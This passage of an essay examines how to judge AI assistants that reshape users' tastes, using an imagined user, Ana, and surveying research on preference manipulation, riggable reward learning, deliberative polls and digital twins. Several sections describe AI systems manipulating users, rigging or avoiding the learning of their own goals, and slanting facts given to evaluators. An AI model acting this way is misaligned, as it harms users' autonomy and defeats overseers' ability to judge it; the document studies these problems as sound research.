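We could idealize Ana in whatever ways she actually wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests that theories of idealized preferences already do this. It argues that conditions such as full information, rational reflection and freedom from pressure are themselves "meta-preferences", or preferences about which preferences should count.

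This at least gives Ana a standard that she can recognize as hers, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as about everything else. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. She could also choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that fixes her present beliefs for ever, so that she never becomes well informed. And if Ana learned that her favourite procedure would make her stop caring about her sister, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

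**The person's idealized attitudes.** We might catch such mistakes by using the procedure that an idealized Ana would choose, but we can't identify the idealized Ana until we have chosen a procedure. We could accept any procedure that the resulting Ana approves of, but brainwashing would pass that test too. Extra checks don't help much either. Ten copies of Ana could spend a thousand years examining every step of her reasoning, but we could still ask why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, and who checks them.

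Starting from Ana's actual attitudes and letting her revise them seems the least bad of these options, and it resembles what thoughtful people already do. But she might end up with different attitudes depending on what she happened to think about first.

### The order of learning

People's values often depend on accidents of timing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met somebody else that year, he might now have different values. Order can matter even to an idealized person who eventually reads everything and meets everyone, because what he learns early affects how he responds to what he learns later.

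In a simple model, Ana has one good memory of her old friends, worth 2 points in their favour, and one bad memory, worth 2 points against them. Whichever memory she considers first makes her suspicious of the other, which then counts for only half. She considers the same two memories in either order, but if she starts with the good one, she ends at 2 − 1 = 1 and wants to see her friends, while if she starts with the bad one, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1 and doesn't.

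We could add that a rational person wouldn't give extra weight to what she learned first. This solves the problem in the simple model, where the extra weight is plainly a bias. It is less convincing when early experience changes what someone can enjoy, as when a child who grows up with music hears more in it for the rest of her life.

There may also be no final opinion. Many philosophers hope that reflection will bring a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases into agreement. A commenter in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* says we don't know that anyone's moral judgements would ever settle down. A person might reach different end points depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or she might never reach one because she keeps changing her mind whenever she revisits old arguments.

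### A parliament of selves

One reply, from crazy88 and their co-author, is a parliament inspired by Bostrom. An AI system would simulate many versions of Ana that start from different dates and develop along different paths, then appoint some of them to vote and trade with one another.

Trades are useful because the selves care about different things. One Ana may care most about keeping her old friendships, and another about keeping her evening routine. They could agree on dinner with the friends every Thursday and the quiz on the other nights. A straight vote between all friends and all quizzes would rule out this compromise. The parliament also avoids Sobel's amnesia, since no member has to live more than one life.

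For the same reason, no member knows what all the other lives are like, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own. How the members are chosen also matters, as crazy88 and a co-author point out. If most of the lives Ana could live would drive her mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

The members need a common scale as well. If the Ana who misses her friends rates seeing them at 10 and the Ana who likes her routine rates the routine at 6, we can't conclude that the friends matter more, because one Ana may use higher numbers. Economists face the same problem when they compare the welfare of different people. The comparison may be a little easier here because the selves share a history, but their disagreement shows they no longer share an outlook.

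The parliament appeals to Yudkowsky, as extrapolation does, because a computer might be able to run it. This seems right, since an AI system that has to act needs some way to combine conflicting advice, and a parliament is fairer than picking one self at random. But the outcome depends on the seats, the scale and the voting rule, so a clear result would not show that Ana's informed selves agreed.

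### Hoping that the selves agree

These differences might disappear with enough reflection, but nobody has given a good reason to count on it. If one Ana expects her friends to be angry with her and another expects them to be delighted, learning how they react will settle the disagreement. Perhaps most disagreements between a person's possible selves are like this and the rest are small, which Carlsmith allows would be convenient.

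Some people might say that we should assume Ana's selves would all agree, even though we don't know that they would. If they would agree, she gains by deferring to them, and if they wouldn't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this makes sense only for people who are unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose a great deal by giving up something she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for a more or less arbitrary result. This is a good reply, but it is awkward in Ana's case because her firm conviction that her present life is good is what we were trying to check.

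Carlsmith also suggests tolerating some disagreement. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Similarly, few of his informed selves are likely to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagree about other things, so he can conclude that doing either would be a mistake for him.

### Accepting only what every self agrees on

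We could turn this into a rule and accept a verdict only if every qualified idealized self agrees with it. Suppose the question is what part AI assistants should play in people's lives, and there are three possible futures:

- **A:** Assistants give advice, but people plan their own days.
- **B:** Assistants plan most people's days for them, as Ana's does now.
- **C:** Nobody has an assistant.

Three idealized Anas rank these futures. "Early Ana" starts from Ana as she was before she had the assistant, and ranks them A-C-B. "Friends-first Ana" starts from the present Ana, learns about her old friendships before anything else, and ranks them A-B-C. "Quiz-first Ana" also starts from the present Ana but learns first about the pleasures of her current routine, and ranks them B-A-C.

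| Comparison | Friends-first Ana | Early Ana | Quiz-first Ana | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B | No |
| A or C | A | A | A | Yes, A is better |
| B or C | B | C | B | No |

The only settled comparison is that A is better than C, so Ana shouldn't support a ban on assistants if a future with purely advisory ones is possible. But she still doesn't know whether A is better than B, which is the question that arises in her own life. And if A is unattainable, perhaps because companies always turn their advisors into planners, she has no basis for choosing between B and C.

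A majority vote would give more answers. Two of the three selves prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, so the order would be A-B-C. But if we added two more selves like Quiz-first Ana, B would beat A by three votes to two. To rely on a majority, we'd need a reason for including a particular number of selves of each kind, and it's hard to think of one.

Unanimity depends on which kinds of self we include, not on these numbers, so two extra copies of Quiz-first Ana would change nothing in the table. Adding a new kind of self, however, can only remove verdicts. If a fourth Ana concludes that even advice from a machine weakens friendships, and ranks the futures C-A-B, no verdicts are left. We could restore the old verdict by declaring her unqualified. That is easy to justify for a brick-eater, but the fourth Ana sounds perfectly sensible. To justify excluding her, we would have to say what a good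 idealization is, which was Carlsmith's original problem.

Agreement among many different selves can be informative. If ten selves compared two futures by tossing coins, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512, so their agreement would need some other explanation. The future they chose may really suit Ana better, or all ten may have started from women with the same upbringing or the same assistant.

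### What agreement can decide about AI

Unanimous verdicts are probably most useful for ruling out disasters. Ana's idealized selves could disagree about quizzes, friends and cellos and still all reject a future where an AI system kills everyone or leaves them in constant pain. Different people's idealized selves might agree on that too, although Yudkowsky's scenario of widespread selfishness shows that this isn't guaranteed.

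People who disagree about goals may still agree about means. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, argues that almost any set of goals requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. It proposes these as minimum standards for all AI systems and leaves most questions about ultimate values open. Early Ana and Quiz-first Ana want different evenings, but both would want an assistant that gets the bus times right.

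Honesty is a harder case, because an idealized self might welcome some comforting lies. *Position* accepts that a system following humanity's extrapolated wishes could conclude that people would endorse benevolent deception, but *Position* would still forbid it. The honesty part of the floor therefore doesn't rest on what idealized selves agree about. It may still be a good rule, but it needs a different justification. The floor also leaves open the choice between A and B, since an honest, accurate and competent assistant could still plan everybody's day.

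An AI system also needs a rule for when the selves disagree. The cautious rule is to change nothing unless they all approve, but its effect depends on the starting point. In the example, a world without assistants would move from C to A, because every Ana prefers A. A world already at A would stay there. A world at B would also stay there, because Quiz-first Ana would veto any move. So if assistants gradually took over planning people's days before anyone applied the rule, the rule would preserve that result, even though two of the three Anas think it worse than A.

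Carroll and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they compared eight ways to define what an AI system should aim at when people's preferences can change. One definition rewards influencing those preferences only when the influence is unambiguously desirable. They concluded that all eight either risk encouraging undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that some make doing nothing the only optimal behaviour in many situations.

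They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend can persuade Ana to come to dinner without consulting all her possible selves. If Ana has a bad time, she can go home early and the friend can apologize. It is reasonable to act on incomplete verdicts about small things because mistakes like this are easy to correct. That is much less reassuring for a choice between whole futures, where a mistake may take decades to notice and may be impossible to reverse.

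## Whether the test can be protected from manipulation

The main reason for asking what people would want with full information, rather than what they like now, was that an AI system can train them to like whatever it gives them. If a system can also manufacture their informed approval, changing the question gains very little. Whether it can depends mostly on which version of Ana we inform and what we count as information.

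### Three ways to score a policy

Suppose five years ago Ana's assistant had a choice of three policies. It could run her errands and leave her tastes alone. It could train her to love the nightly quiz and the dramas, as it actually did. Or it could find her a good cello teacher and help her practise.

Let π be a policy and x(π) the life it leads to. Let b be the tastes of Ana's baseline self, the Ana of five years ago, and let t(π) be the tastes she ends up with under π. V(x, t) is the score out of 10 that someone with tastes t gives to life x, and I(b) is what the baseline tastes become after idealization. We could then score a policy in any of these ways:

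- V(x(π), t(π)) uses the tastes that the policy produces.
- V(x(π), b) uses the baseline self's tastes as they are.
- V(x(π), I(b)) uses the baseline self's tastes after idealization.

Ana would give the undisturbed life a 6 before and after living it. She would have given the quiz life a 3 beforehand, and she gives it a 9 now. Five years ago she was making no progress on the cello and expected lessons to mean more years of scales, so she would have given the musical life a 4. After living it she would give it a 9. If she had known beforehand how fast she would improve with a better teacher, and how much she would enjoy playing in a quartet, she would have given it an 8. Suppose this information would not have changed her other two scores.

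| Policy | Resulting tastes | Baseline tastes | Informed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her tastes alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Train her to love the quiz | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Teach her music | 9 | 4 | 8 |

Scoring a life by the tastes a person ends up with rewards engineering those tastes. It ranks the quiz life above the undisturbed one and level with the musical one. The quiz life would probably pull ahead of the musical one over time, because a system that engineers tastes can keep looking for ones that are easier to satisfy, while a cello teacher can only cultivate a taste for the cello.

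Judging by baseline tastes rules out the quiz life, but it also rules out the lessons, since 4 is less than 6. It would do the same to any education whose value people can see only afterwards.

The informed baseline ranks music first and the quiz last, as most people would want, but only because Ana's score of 4 for the musical life rested on two mistakes that facts could correct. Suppose the best thing about that life is hearing what a trained ear hears in a cello suite, and no description gets this across. Ana's informed baseline self would then still give it a 4. We could include the training in her idealization, which would raise the score to 9. But a defender of the quiz could then say that she must also acquire a quiz-lover's tastes to appreciate the quiz life properly, which would raise that score to 9 as well.

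In the symbols above, if idealization changes nothing, I(b) is b, and the test forbids learning. If idealization includes everything the policy would do to Ana, I(b) becomes t(π), and the test rewards manipulation. The informed baseline separates the teacher from the manipulator only if information alone changes her score for music but not her score for the quiz.

### Choosing the baseline self

Even without manipulation, information may not settle which future is better. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, a struggling artist who might become a successful banker. Paul's preferences in this example are those he would have after ideal, fully informed deliberation. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can consider to 1 for the best, Paul the artist gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a lottery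 with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, but he would give it 1 if he became that banker.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, banking raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's interest in shaping who he becomes. If we judge by the artist's preferences throughout, banking lowers his welfare to 0.3, and turning the contented banker back into an artist would count as benefiting him. Averaging doesn't help much. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, an average weighted by time would imply that evening classes in art appreciation improved his life, even if he saw no value in them.

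Voorhoeve adds that some changes of taste don't cause this problem. A woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. Her earlier and later selves agree that she should have whichever dinner she will enjoy more. The problem arises when people care which tastes they have, as Paul does about art. So an assistant could nudge Ana from fish to steak without raising the problem, but nudging her from her friends to the quiz would raise it if she had cared about being someone who keeps her friends.

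He sets aside cases where coercion or subversion of someone's ability to think caused the change, and he allows that the earlier preferences might then take priority. If the assistant subverted Ana's judgement, this gives us a reason to start from the Ana of five years ago. If it only taught her things, starting there would discard what she learned. We therefore need to know whether the assistant manipulated her before we can choose the baseline self, but the baseline self was supposed to help us find that out.

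Using a fresh baseline every year might avoid the choice, but small changes could still add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets the assistant raise Ana's score for the quiz life by at most one point a year, measured from her score the year before. The assistant could raise her score from 3 to 9 in six years without breaking the rule.

Another option is to ask what Ana would be like now if she had never had the assistant. Unlike the Ana of five years ago, this Ana has had five more years of ordinary experience and may have changed her mind about many things. But she is hypothetical, and she hasn't learned anything that only the assistant could have taught her.

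### Removing the reason to manipulate

AI researchers have mostly worked on a narrower problem than the philosophers have. They ask how to build a system that has no incentive to change what people want, even if nobody can say which desires are good.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to scoring outcomes by the tastes people end up with, though nobody chose the methods for that reason. Clicks on an item depend on the user's tastes when it appears, so a recommender that learns to maximize clicks over time can get more of them by changing those tastes first. Training a chatbot on ratings has a similar effect, because people rate its answers after reading them, when the answers may already have changed their tastes.

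Making a system plan less far ahead prevents only some kinds of influence. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories benefits the system only from the third showing, so a system that plans two steps ahead won't try it. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while a more far-sighted one may not.

A more direct approach gives a system credit under several sets of tastes at once. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They built the simulation so that users with certain tastes behaved more predictably and were therefore easier to engage. A recommender trained only on long-term engagement pushed users towards those tastes. It earned an average total of 7.49 by users' tastes at each moment, but −0.08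 by their initial tastes, the same pattern as Ana's 9 and 3.

The researchers then trained a recommender to satisfy three sets of tastes at once: users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. It scored 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by initial ones. So in this simulation, manipulation fell substantially with only a fairly modest loss of engagement. However, the researchers had deliberately built in a strong incentive to manipulate, and real people's tastes surely change in more complicated ways.

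The researchers used the random recommender as a stand-in. Ideally, they would have learned how tastes develop in an "omniscient" user, who can see and take in all the available content. Such a user is close to an informed baseline self. Random selection removes the recommender's influence, but it doesn't make users well informed. If most of the catalogue is quiz shows, for example, they will mostly see quiz shows.

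Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different way to remove the motive to manipulate. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. People's preferences are their main example. In their causal diagram, the system's actions affect its reward along several paths, some of which run through the delicate part. The system gets credit only for effects along the other paths. To calculate this credit, its designers score the results as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

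This method removes the assistant's motive to manipulate Ana, but it also removes its motive to educate her. Because its score would depend on the tastes she would have had anyway, the assistant would gain nothing by training her to love quizzes or teaching her to love the cello. If her tastes would not have changed under the default, the musical life still scores 4.

The assistant might also change her tastes by accident while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and therefore require that people's tastes be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people meet influences that pull in many directions, but Ana meets mostly one influence. Experiments also can't measure the effects the method needs beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a model of how her tastes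 would have developed.

### Systems that choose their own teacher

A system that aims at informed approval has to learn what people would approve of, and it may act on its best guess while it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study how this can go wrong. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 to a child whose goal is to be a banker, and 1 to a child whose goal is to be a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process *riggable*.

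Riggable learners can do worse by every standard they are considering. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score, whichever career the child ends up with. A child that wants the highest final score still asks her, because it would then score 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 as a doctor. Yet it could have become a banker without asking anyone and kept the extra point.

They may also avoid finding out. In a simulated version of the example, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An agent that had asked neither treated the two careers as equally likely, so it valued heading straight for the banker's money at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). By the standard its parents would have given it, this was worth −0.1. The agent therefore did better by its own count as long as it never asked. Similarly, an assistant that suspected the informed Ana would dislike the quiz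 might never investigate.

A learner can still manipulate the test even if it can't shift the average answer. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and it will get a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if it loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the agent changes the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

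One proposed protection is to use a learning process that is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts the system's actions can't change. If someone tells a system to pursue the goal she sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the system can't change the note inside. If she tells it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. She can safely tell it to pursue the goal the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the system on.

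This last instruction would stop the assistant from improving its score by retraining Ana, because it would be aiming at what she would have wanted without it. However, the envelope exists only in an imagined world, so the assistant would have to work out its contents and could get them wrong.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable system therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone. This is a drawback for anyone who expects to discover mistakes later and wants to correct them.

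### Recent work on legitimate change

Two recent papers focus more on deciding which changes to accept than on stopping influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which judgements an AI system should follow when a person's moral judgements change over time. It argues that the system should take account of "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from thinking a case through, and may sometimes ignore others. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what caused the change, which can't be determined from Ana's ratings.

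*Constructive Alignment* goes further and proposes that designers should govern how people's preferences develop. It distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. This division is useful because a change in what Ana feels like doing tonight is much less worrying than a change in what kind of friend she wants to be. A designer could allow a good deal of influence over how she spends her evenings while protecting her commitments.

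Under the paper's conditions, changes must be coherent and grounded in evidence, the person must endorse them on reflection, and they must stay within bounds that exclude manipulation. Most people would accept these conditions, but requiring endorsement brings back the original question, because Ana now reflects on her five years with the assistant as someone it has trained.

### Arguments that inform and arguments that reprogram

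Like praise and habit, words can change what people want, and any full idealization includes a lot of words.

Suppose someone tells Ana that her old friend Marta has been ill and keeps asking after her. If Ana then wants to see Marta, she has learned something and responded to it. Now suppose the assistant tests thousands of drafts of a short story until it finds one that makes people with Ana's history despise their old friends. The story contains nothing false. It presents the same problem as the novel that turns its readers into egoists, because if Ana had read everything, she might think the story had helped her see her friends as they really are.

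Treating an influence as suspect if it would have worked for any conclusion can flag harmless influences and miss manipulative ones. The rule has some basis, since a speaker who could have persuaded Ana of the opposite just as easily has given her no evidence for what he said. But most people who love their home town would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few would call this brainwashing. The story about the friends may work only because of what it says, so the rule could miss it.

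We could instead ask whether the effect would last once people knew the rest of the facts. This would reveal bias in the selection of facts they had heard. Suppose there are forty true facts about Ana's friends. Twenty would each raise her wish to see them by one point, and the other twenty would each lower it by one point. Learning all forty would leave her wish unchanged, but someone who chose which ten she heard could move it ten points in either direction. Full information undoes this kind of manipulation as long as she can take in all forty facts. The story may still affect her after that, because it changes how she feels about the facts and doesn't need to hide any.

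Some influence involves no argument. *Constructive Alignment* cites psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. An assistant could use this by offering Ana a small, honest choice every evening between the quiz and something slightly worse. Over the years she would come to like quizzes. She could review every choice with full information and find no mistake.

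Sobel's standard, that a desire should respond to accurate information about its object, probably works best in these cases. Ana learns from the news about Marta what a visit would be like, while the story mostly plays on her resentments. The standard is much harder to apply to a general outlook, such as egoism, because its object is a whole way of living, and egoists and altruists may disagree about what an accurate picture of that would include.

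Another clue is what a change leaves someone able to do. After five years of lessons, Ana could tell a good performance from a bad one, including her own, and could explain what would make her give up the cello. If the assistant's training has left her unable to name anything that would count against the quiz, we have a reason to distrust her love for it. People in love often can't name anything that would count against the person they love, so the clue isn't conclusive.

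### Procedures that approve of themselves

If we aren't sure whether a procedure informs people or reprograms them, we might ask people who have been through it whether they approve of it. In the earlier symbols, procedure I passes this check if the person with tastes I(b) approves of I.

One check on a procedure for informing people is to ask them afterward whether they approve of it. If Ana sat through a month of lectures and then said the lecturers had bullied her, we should doubt the views she acquired there. But approval shows very little. People who had been brainwashed would approve too, because a procedure that changes what people value also changes the values they use to judge it.

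Asking beforehand is more informative. Five years ago, the assistant could have told Ana exactly what each policy would do to her and asked for her permission. She would presumably have agreed to the lessons and refused the quiz. She would have answered before the assistant had trained her, though its salesmanship could still have swayed her.

Asking beforehand fails in two ways. People refuse to learn things that threaten their present views, as when a man won't open a geology book because it might shake his belief that the earth is 6,000 years old. They also agree to changes they will hate. Derek, who longs to be a poet, would let his assistant push him into it. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, he would then score each further period as a poet at −10. An assistant that followed his original wishes would go on encouraging him, so relying on baseline tastes doesn't always remove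 the incentive to change people, and it doesn't protect the person they become.

We could require approval both beforehand and afterwards. Carroll and colleagues define a strict version in their 2024 paper. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if the person would score it at least as high as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach under any policy. The musical life fails this test because the uninformed Ana prefers the undisturbed life by 6 to 4. That objection disappears if we consult her informed self instead, who prefers music by 8 to 6.

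Another obstacle is that the definition counts every state the person could reach, including states that no one ever brings about, such as the one in which Ana loves quizzes. If that Ana would rather have been left alone than taught the cello, she can veto the lessons even in a world where nobody trained her to love quizzes. It seems odd to give a vote to someone who exists only if the manipulation goes ahead. But to exclude her, we would again need to say which influences are legitimate, and the rule was meant to avoid that.

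### When the system supplies the facts

The informed baseline self gives the quiz life only a 3 because she knows what it is really like. Suppose the assistant writes the description she relies on. It mentions five years of evenings that she enjoyed, the warmth of the praise and the end of her loneliness. It leaves out Marta's illness and correctly reports that Ana rarely thinks about her old friends. The baseline self might now give the quiz life a 7. The assistant would have changed the verdict without changing her tastes, and with less effort than retraining her would take.

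So an assistant that can't alter the baseline self may instead manipulate what she is told, even if it has to keep everything accurate. *Constructive Alignment* mentions an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients would survive than how many would die, although the numbers meant the same thing. An assistant that knows Ana well can choose, for every fact, the true wording that suits its goal.

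One remedy, as with the envelope, is to allow the baseline self only the facts she would have had if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant could not slant those facts, but they may not be enough. It may be the only source of information about how it trained Ana or what her evenings have been like, and the baseline self needs that information to judge what it did. An outside inspector could collect it instead, but much of the inspector's evidence would come from the assistant's own records.

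Even an honest attempt to predict someone's verdict can err in the manipulator's favour. In the recommender study, the researchers also trained a model to estimate users' tastes from the records of earlier recommenders, and used it to assess the recommender that pushed users towards predictable tastes. Judged by users' initial tastes, the model gave that recommender 1.28, when the correct score was −0.08. Judged by the tastes users would have developed with random items, it gave 2.05, when the correct score was −1.09. The model still ranked it below the recommender trained on all three standards, which is encouraging. But nobody was trying to deceive the model, and a system that gained from its errors would have an incentive to find more of them.

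### People with no untouched baseline

Someone born in 2030 who has an assistant from infancy has no earlier tastes for the test to start from. Ana's tastes five years ago were not a pure baseline either, since they came partly from her parents, from advertising and from the recommenders on her phone. She was still a useful judge of the assistant because it had not shaped her tastes and, in particular, nobody had shaped them to make her approve of it. For a child, we might look for tastes she got from people or groups with no stake in her opinion of the assistant, such as a grandmother or a local football club. These tastes will be harder to find if they use the same assistant.

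The alternative is to imagine the child without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They admit that "nothing" can be hard to define in practice, and say that designers should be especially careful about influence where it is especially hard. For an adult who tries a new app, it means roughly that life goes on as before. But a child without an assistant, in a society where everyone else has one, might be lonely and badly educated, and her tastes would reflect that. If we remove the assistants from the whole society, she has a different childhood, with different teachers and friends, and perhaps different parents.

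We could also let her ancestors, the people alive today, judge. The systems of 2080 would at least not have shaped their baseline. But *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that values differ between generations, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that societies change as people with new formative experiences replace older ones. Most of us would not want the people of 1850 to have set our tastes, even if they had been fully informed. Judging the people of 2080 by our standards would do to them what scoring by baseline tastes did to Ana's cello lessons.

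Perhaps the best we can do for such a child is to imagine several childhoods, some with different kinds of assistants and some with none, and look for what the informed adults she would become agree on. If nearly all of them would be horrified by her life, that is strong evidence against it. Where they disagree, someone has to decide which childhood should count as hers, and she has no tastes from before the assistant to guide the choice.

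## Who would compute the verdict, and how accurately

Using Ana's informed approval as a test requires estimating it, and several groups already make similar estimates. Pollsters survey a sample of the public, inform them, and survey them again. Political scientists calculate how better-informed people would have voted, relatives guess what unconscious patients would have wanted, and AI companies build simulations of particular people. These groups differ considerably in how accurate their estimates are and in how much of a stake they have in the answer.

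### Informing real people and asking again

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) describe the procedure in *DeliberationBench*. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they poll the same people again.

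Hewitt and colleagues say that substantial changes in average opinion are not unusual, but on some panels it hardly changes. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured finishing them at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study, and 59.2% after a three-day session. These figures leave out the undecided, and switches in opposite directions cancel out, so more people may have changed their minds than the averages suggest.

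Another poll, America in One Room, brought together 526 American voters in 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that the voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

A great advantage of a deliberative poll is that real people give the answers and can explain them. But a few days of reading and discussion would leave them far from fully informed. People can learn in a weekend how the cost of a reactor compares with that of a gas plant, but not what it is like to live with an AI assistant for five years. They also come to the poll with their existing tastes, so Ana would judge the briefing with the tastes her assistant had trained.

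The organizers of a deliberation choose the reading, the experts and the questions, and they may have a stake in the result. Meta makes chatbots, for instance, and its 2023 Community Forum asked 393 Americans to deliberate about matters such as how humanlike chatbots should be. Letting opponents vet the materials helps when everyone knows who the opponents are, but it helps less with a new technology whose harms nobody has yet noticed.

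### Calculating how informed people would vote

Statisticians can estimate informed opinion without holding a meeting. In a 1996 article on American presidential elections, Larry Bartels compared the votes of well-informed and poorly informed people from similar backgrounds, and used the differences to estimate how a fully informed electorate would have voted. He found that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus used a similar method for opinions on policy.

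Suppose 40% of nurses who do badly on a political quiz support a new tax, compared with 60% of those who do well. If three quarters of nurses do badly, actual support among nurses is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. The model assumes that low scorers would support the tax at the same rate as high scorers if they knew as much, so its estimate of informed support is 60%. A real model makes this adjustment for many characteristics at once.

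The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using such models in what he calls modelled democracy. Political decisions would be guided by a model's estimate of what the public would want if it were better informed, based on the preferences people state. This takes nobody's vote away, unlike proposals to let only knowledgeable people vote.

The assumption about the nurses is the weak point, because those who follow politics may also be more ambitious or have richer parents, which could explain their support for the tax better than their knowledge does. A statistician can adjust only for what the survey recorded. The same problem would affect a comparison between customers who know how Ana's assistant works and customers who don't, since people who already distrust it are more likely to find out. A quiz writer who wants the tax could also fill the quiz with questions that its supporters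 tend to get right.

We could test the estimate of 60% by informing a random group of nurses and asking them, but that would be a deliberative poll.

### Predicting what patients would have wanted

When a patient can't make her own medical decisions, doctors may ask a relative to choose as she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that relatives often guess wrong and find the task very stressful. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds that estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. Relatives may also stand to inherit, or face years of caring for the patient.

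In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using an algorithm to estimate what treatment an unconscious patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that large surveys would record people's age, religion, education and so on, together with the treatments they would want in various situations. A model could then base its estimate on the answers of people similar to the patient. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine in Munich described a working example in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, its models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the people's own partners.

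Whether 70.6% is impressive depends on how varied people's wishes are. If 70% of a population want resuscitation, a rule that always predicts "resuscitate" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. Beating the partners is a more useful result, because a hospital has to rely on someone.

Critics objected that a prediction from age and religion doesn't respect the patient as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes training a language model on data about the patient himself, such as his writing. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such a model, called a P4, faces the dilemma in its title. If a man's emails discuss ventilators, his doctors can read them, and if the emails don't, it is unclear what the model could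 learn from them. This seems too strict, since a model might find a pattern in a thousand emails that no doctor has time to read. But current models don't reliably find such patterns. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's moral decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted about 82% of decisions correctly when it had to choose and 76% when indecision was also an option.

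### Simulating particular people

A more ambitious method is to build a language model that answers any question as a particular person would, which researchers call a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They then tested simulations of these people on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Simulations that used only demographic facts matched the person's answer 60.4% of the time. Using interviews instead raised this to 69.4%, and combining interviews with other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so the combined simulations did about 92% as well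 as the people themselves. A model further trained on other participants' answers reached 75.2%. But the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices with money at stake.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built the twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins.

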